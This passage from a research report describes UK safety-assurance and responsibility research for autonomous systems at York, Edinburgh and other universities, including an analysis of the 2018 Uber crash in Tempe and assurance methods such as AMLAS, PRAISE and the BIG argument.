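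*Mind the Gaps* points to the opposite danger, that a harmed patient may have nobody to claim against, because a clinician who reasonably relied on the software was not negligent. Whether the clinician or the patient bears the loss would therefore depend heavily on when courts consider such reliance reasonable.

### Mapping roles before an accident

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding such overburdened people, ideally before anyone comes to harm. A team of specialists lists the people, institutions and AI systems involved in building and running a system, their tasks, and what they produce or use, such as data and warnings. The team draws these as a diagram, with labelled arrows showing who is responsible for a task, who uses its output and who is subordinate to whom.

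The team then checks each task against a list of guidewords, prompts that safety engineers already use to identify possible failures. The task might be missing, late, insufficient or duplicated, or the person responsible might be overloaded or poorly suited to it. The team considers how each problem would affect safety, and may add a task or reassign an existing one.

Ryan and colleagues first tried the method on a real accident. In 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept reclassifying her and lost the information about her path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. The safety driver was distracted and intervened too late, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family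 out of court.

The diagram connects the driver's failure to earlier ones. Uber's inadequate risk analysis contributed to the poor performance of the driving software, and the software's late warning left the driver less time to react. Uber had also failed to monitor whether she was paying attention. Ryan and colleagues conclude that these failures increased the burden on her. Their account of how a liability sink can form is convincing, but official investigators had already established most of the facts, so it does not show that the method would have revealed the danger beforehand.

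In a later white paper, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues analysed the crash again and changed some of the labels. In 2024 they had judged Uber's poor safety culture morally attributable to the company, but had treated its weak risk analysis only as a cause, because the staff were under heavy pressure. In the white paper they call Uber answerable, meaning that others can reasonably ask it to justify its conduct, whether or not it deserves blame. They made the change partly because practitioners' comments had persuaded them that the earlier terms could be too condemnatory, a sensible concern in a field that relies on people to report their own mistakes. But the change also shows how much the labels depend on judgement, and Ryan and colleagues leave it to future research to set criteria for assigning them.

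Their other example concerns possible future harm from a tool that York researchers were developing. The tool predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. It gives the clinician a second opinion. A patient wrongly rated as low risk may go without treatment, and one wrongly rated as high risk may have treatment they don't need.

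The researchers mapped everyone from the clinic staff who had recorded the training data to the regulator and the patient. When they applied the guidewords to the task of maintaining the patient database, they identified bias as a possible failure. Records for patients from deprived areas had more missing values, so the tool might work less well for them. Staff at many clinics had built up the database over years, and no single person was responsible for the gaps. Ryan and colleagues therefore added tasks to the model to reduce the effect of the bias on safety. This analysis comes closer to the project's original aim than the Tempe analysis does, because it concerns harm that people can still prevent. But the failures in the model are hypothetical, and the white paper includes no test of whether the extra tasks make patients safer.

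### The promised assurance case

York does not appear to have published a complete responsibility assurance case. The white paper more modestly proposes that engineers include responsibility diagrams as evidence in an ordinary safety case. A regulator could then see who has which duties and where gaps remain. This is useful, but York had promised an argument that the whole allocation of responsibility was sufficient and complete. Ryan and colleagues consider it infeasible to document and link every decision that could affect safety, so completeness may have been an unrealistic aim.

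The published case studies also differ from the plan. York had said that outside partners would take a leading role in defining and conducting them. Its listed partners included the driverless-car company Wayve, the vehicle-engineering firm Horiba Mira, Sheffield Robotics and a Bradford hospital trust. In 2023 Habli spoke of examples from healthcare, driving and manufacturing. The main published examples are an invented ship collision, a crash that the team analysed from public reports, and a diabetes tool that York researchers were building themselves. The diabetes tool comes closest to what York had promised. No partner-led case study from the car industry or manufacturing seems to have appeared.

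### Other approaches within TAS

The team behind Edinburgh's project, Making Systems Answer, shared York's view that software cannot answer for its own actions. Edinburgh Innovations' *Ensuring Responsible Governance of AI and Autonomous Systems* values the work at £690,000, almost the same as York's grant. The project's leader, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, told Riley that responsibility gaps are nothing new, because people often act without full knowledge or control. She thought people become more responsible over time by answering to one another. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy professor awarded EPSRC UKRI grant*, the team planned tools and guides to help autonomous systems do the same. Vallor used "system" to mean the people and organisations as well as the software. One idea was a software mediator to help them communicate with those the system affects.

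York and Edinburgh would therefore treat some accidents differently. If nobody could have foreseen that the care robot would mistake a groan for a reply, nobody would meet York's conditions for moral responsibility. On Edinburgh's approach, the manufacturer and the care home could still owe the family an explanation. The white paper's shift to answerability brings York closer to Edinburgh's view, although Ryan and colleagues took the concept from other philosophers.

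Researchers at Southampton wanted software to help reason about responsibility. Yazdanpanah and Gerding, in *Responsibility ascription in trustworthy autonomous systems*, call for tools that can represent the responsibilities of both humans and AI agents. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* extends this to AI systems that work out who is responsible for a future task or a past failure. Ryan and colleagues object to programming an AI system to be responsible, since no practical way to do so is known. But software could reason about responsibility without being responsible itself. For example, a care robot could work out that the night carer is responsible for answering its calls, and alert someone else if that carer is away. This would fit York's framework, which allows AI systems to have tasks.

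Manchester's project concerned computational agent responsibility, or responsibility as it applies to software agents. For Oxford's project, RAILS, Lars Kunze described a driving test for autonomous vehicles and a "responsible AI index" that would score machine-learning models on sustainability, transparency and robustness. Such measures could provide evidence that a developer had met its duties, but would not establish who had those duties.

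The Edinburgh declaration of July 2023 records what the four projects agreed on, and the teams planned a longer version with concrete examples. RAi UK describes it as the start of a wider conversation about responsible AI, and notes that it does not necessarily represent the views of the whole TAS programme. In May 2023, Habli, Vallor and Kunze had agreed on Riley's podcast that engineers need to work with other disciplines and that developers must monitor their systems after release. Habli added that engineers could not wait for regulators, because autonomous vehicles were already on the streets. Vallor asked who would pay for the monitoring, since the public was already doing much of it by reporting failures.

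## How far did the two programmes share people, money and results?

Of the eight people on York's AR-TAS team page, five also worked for AAIP. Habli had the most roles. He led AR-TAS, co-led AAIP's research and was an investigator on the Node in Resilience. AAIP's director, the software engineering professor John McDermid, was an investigator on AR-TAS. The table shows the York researchers known to have worked in both programmes.

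| Researcher | Role in AAIP | Role in TAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim Habli | Co-leader of research | Leader of AR-TAS, investigator on the Node in Resilience |
| John McDermid | Director | Co-investigator on AR-TAS |
| Radu Calinescu | Team member | Leader of the Node in Resilience |
| Richard Hawkins | Team member from 2018 | Assurance work in the Oxford-led RAILS project |
| Zoe Porter | Research associate | Researcher co-investigator on AR-TAS |
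| Philippa Ryan | Research fellow | Researcher co-investigator on AR-TAS |
| Joanna Al-Qaddoumi | Research associate | Research associate on AR-TAS |

The other three members of the AR-TAS team came from philosophy and law. Annette Zimmermann studies the ethics and politics of machine learning, Paul Noordhof works on causation, and Phillip Morgan specialises in tort, the law on compensation for harm. Morgan had already written *Mind the Gaps* with Habli, McDermid and Porter, so UKRI's grant mostly enlarged an existing group.

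The Node in Resilience was less of an AAIP project. Of its 13 investigators, only Calinescu and Habli are in the table.

Job titles don't show which programme paid for each person's time. York describes Ryan as a fellow of both AAIP and AR-TAS, but Porter and Al-Qaddoumi only as AAIP research associates, even though both were on the AR-TAS team. Either UKRI or AAIP may have paid for the time they spent on AR-TAS.

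### AAIP's influence on the design of TAS

AAIP researchers were involved with TAS before the government launched it. Helen Niblock, a regional head at EPSRC, described their involvement in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's interview *How has the research landscape for safe autonomous systems changed?* While EPSRC was preparing the business case for TAS, it discussed the programme and the topics of its Nodes with members of AAIP. Niblock said these conversations influenced TAS's strategy and priorities.

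This evidence is useful because it comes from the funder, but AAIP's successor published the interview to promote AAIP's impact. Niblock did not say which topics York had suggested, so it is unclear whether they included resilience, the topic of the Node York went on to lead. York still had to win the Node grant in an open competition, though the earlier discussions would have given its researchers a good idea of what EPSRC wanted.

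AAIP probably had more influence on what TAS covered than on whether the government paid for it. EPSRC's spending on AI was already rising sharply. By Niblock's figures, its portfolio of AI technology research grew from £56 million in 2016 to £128 million in 2022, and its AI training portfolio from £31 million to £102 million.

The interview also presents the Node in Resilience as a sign of AAIP's influence, and calls the Node's leader "AAIP's Professor Radu Calinescu". Anyone adding up the two programmes' achievements could therefore easily count the Node twice.

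### Separate funders and a shared robot

The two programmes had separate budgets, but York listed AAIP's main funder, Lloyd's Register Foundation, as a project partner in AR-TAS. Jan Przydatek, the foundation's director of technologies, was one of ten experts who advised the AR-TAS team. UKRI paid for the research, and York does not describe the foundation as a funder of AR-TAS.

Equipment and prototypes paid for by one programme could also benefit the other. The clearest example is ALMI, the home-help robot that the Node's researchers used to demonstrate their rules about falls and smoke alarms. ALMI uses a TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm, made by the Spanish company PAL Robotics. PAL Robotics' *The collaborative robot TIAGo during project ALMI* names Lloyd's Register Foundation as the project's funder, and the company's *Project overview* gives the funding as £235,000. ALMI was an AAIP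 demonstrator, and the University of York's *Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI)* describes it as a proof of concept.

ALMI's developers wanted the robot to cope with the uncertainty and disruption of an ordinary home while helping someone prepare a meal, which is close to what the Node called technical resilience. The Node's researchers and their collaborators then used the robot to study the social part of resilience. According to the University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, four people wrote the robot's SLEEC rules: a computer scientist, an engineer and two specialists in moral psychology, one of whom also had expertise in law. AAIP had paid for the robot, which became one of the main examples of a method developed under TAS.

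Papers' acknowledgements do not always reveal this kind of sharing, as three of the main York papers show:

| Paper | Names a TAS grant | Names AAIP | AAIP's connection with the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues' 2023 preprint on responsibility | Yes | No | Porter and Ryan held AAIP posts |
| Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) on DeepDECS | Yes | Yes | York describes the method as the product of an AAIP demonstrator |
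| Calinescu and colleagues (2026) on SLEEC norms | Yes | No | The main example, ALMI, was an AAIP demonstrator |

Of the three papers, only DeepDECS credits both programmes. The acknowledgements in the other two omit AAIP, although it was connected with both. This may not be a mistake, because researchers normally acknowledge the grants that paid for a study, and AAIP may not have paid for either of these. Three papers are too few to show how often the programmes shared the cost of research.

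### AMLAS at a TAS conference

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) wanted to share its methods from the start. Its *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018) gave two reasons for working with others: to gain access to their solutions, and to have enough influence to get solutions adopted. TAS gave AAIP an audience for AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), one of its best-known products.

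AMLAS is guidance on building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component, such as the software that recognises pedestrians in a driverless car. It sets out the evidence and argument engineers need at each of six stages, from defining the component's task and safety requirements, through data, training and testing, to deployment. Hawkins and Colin Paterson, another York researcher, published it in 2021 with co-authors including Calinescu and Habli.

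Paterson presented AMLAS that summer at a three-day conference on trust in machines, held by the TAS Hub and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. *Trusting Machines?* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2021) summarises the talk, which used the example of a pedestrian crossing the road. Engineers might first require the software to locate the person to within a few pixels, whatever their pose or the lighting. They would then check whether their data were relevant to the system's real use and covered the full range of conditions. Thousands of daytime photographs, for instance, would be weak evidence for a car that also drives at night.

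Two other talks in the same session dealt with closely related problems. Subramanian Ramamoorthy of Edinburgh discussed how serious the effects of perception errors can be, using pedestrian detection as an example. He presented Vignette, a language that lets engineers describe a kind of environment once and generate many scenarios from it. Engineers using AMLAS could test a component on such scenarios, but Naiseh and colleagues do not report any plan to combine AMLAS with Vignette.

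Christopher Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, spoke about "participatory assurance". Like York's researchers, he wanted developers to justify claims about a system with structured arguments and evidence, but the claims he had in mind were about matters such as privacy and whether people can understand the system's decisions. He also wanted the people affected to help decide which issues mattered most, early enough for developers to act on their views.

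The Node in Resilience was also on the programme. Sanja Dogramadzi of Sheffield described its work on robots that physically assist people, including one that helps them dress. Users differ and their needs can change, so the robot has to adapt while it is in use. Her team used hazard analysis, a standard method in safety engineering, to study how the robot's autonomy and the complexity of its interaction with the user affect safety. One study looked at what happens when the user is distracted during dressing. Another looked at how people make sense of words such as "this" and "that", whose meaning depends on the situation and which a robot could misunderstand, for example by pulling on the wrong sleeve when told "not that arm".

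The conference shows that researchers from the two programmes were exchanging ideas by 2021. This exchange was not yet joint research, but York and the Turing Institute later worked on the area where Paterson's and Burr's subjects overlap.

### From safety to ethics

Before that collaboration began, York researchers had been extending the assurance case to ethics on their own. Porter, Habli, McDermid and Marten Kaas published the result in 2023 as *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. The pattern, known as PRAISE, is a template for arguing that a particular use of an AI system is ethically acceptable.

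PRAISE draws on four ethical principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting human autonomy, and justice. Developers first have to show the system's benefits, its remaining risks and how far it restricts people's choices. To meet the principle of justice, they then have to show that these are fairly distributed among everyone affected. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four because nobody can check the argument without information about the system.

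Porter and colleagues apply the template to an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre. Suppose the service gives its passengers cheap, safe journeys but makes the streets slightly more dangerous for pedestrians who never use it. A safety case might show that the total risk is acceptable, but an ethics case would also have to justify putting the extra risk on people who get little in return. Developers who use PRAISE have to address that question openly, but they cannot use the template to determine how much risk a given benefit is worth.

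### The joint demonstrator

The most direct collaboration between the programmes was a demonstrator by AAIP, the TAS Hub and the Alan Turing Institute. The University of York's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems* says the demonstrator was intended to develop the Turing Institute's method and online platform for building assurance cases. The platform was for arguments about goals such as fairness, accountability, sustainability and explainability.

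York contributed expertise in constructing these arguments. The researchers studied whether AMLAS, the ethics pattern and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) could strengthen the institute's method. GSN draws an assurance case as a diagram, with lines connecting each claim to whatever supports it, so that a reader can see where support is missing.

For example, the developers of software that decides which patients a hospital should see first could use AMLAS to argue that it recognises urgent cases reliably, and PRAISE to argue that it does not unfairly disadvantage patients from deprived areas. They could draw both arguments in one GSN diagram. Patients could help decide which claims the assurance case had to include, as Burr had proposed. The project's two main test areas were digital healthcare and mobile robots, and the researchers hoped to extend the method to other areas.

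Work on the healthcare part began in April 2023, during AAIP's last year. The team planned workshops for that autumn with regulators, policymakers, developers and other researchers. York's account dates from before the workshops, so it describes a plan rather than a tested method. According to that account, the UK government had already promoted the work and used it as a case study. Burr had presented his approach two years earlier, so the government's interest may reflect the Turing Institute's own research more than the collaboration with York.

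### What followed AAIP

AAIP's work continued under the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), which York and Lloyd's Register Foundation launched in May 2024 with McDermid as director. The change seems to have been gradual. York gives 2023 as AAIP's final year, but the centre's news page has AAIP starting a project in April 2024 with the air traffic control company NATS on how to assure automated tools that make decisions. The centre also continued some of AAIP's partnerships, and its *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all* includes the Alan Turing Institute in the centre's network.

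The centre soon took an interest in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, its experts helped to review *Frontier AI: Capabilities and Risks*, a UK government paper. In 2025 Habli, Hawkins and colleagues published *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which sets out a structure for safety cases for both these models and narrower systems. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case addresses safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one covers the social setting as well as the technology, and a grounded one follows established principles of safety engineering, such as taking more care where the risk is greater.

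The BIG argument combines several of York's earlier methods. PRAISE provides the ethical part, SACE (AAIP's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments) covers the whole system in its surroundings, and AMLAS covers the machine-learning components. A company that put a general-purpose model into a care robot would therefore have to show, in addition to the model's test results, that the complete robot was safe in a particular home and that the residents were not bearing risks mainly for someone else's benefit.

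The BIG argument is linked to TAS mostly through people. Habli, McDermid and Ryan had worked on AR-TAS, and Hawkins on RAILS. The argument's methods came largely from AAIP, although Porter, Habli and McDermid developed PRAISE while also working on AR-TAS.

York also won UKRI money for a doctoral training centre, SAINTS, which opened applications for its first students in January 2024. The centre studies the "lifelong" safety assurance of autonomous systems that use AI, taking up Kelly's question from 2018 about systems that keep changing in use. UKRI funded both SAINTS and TAS, but the centre's subject connects it more closely with AAIP.
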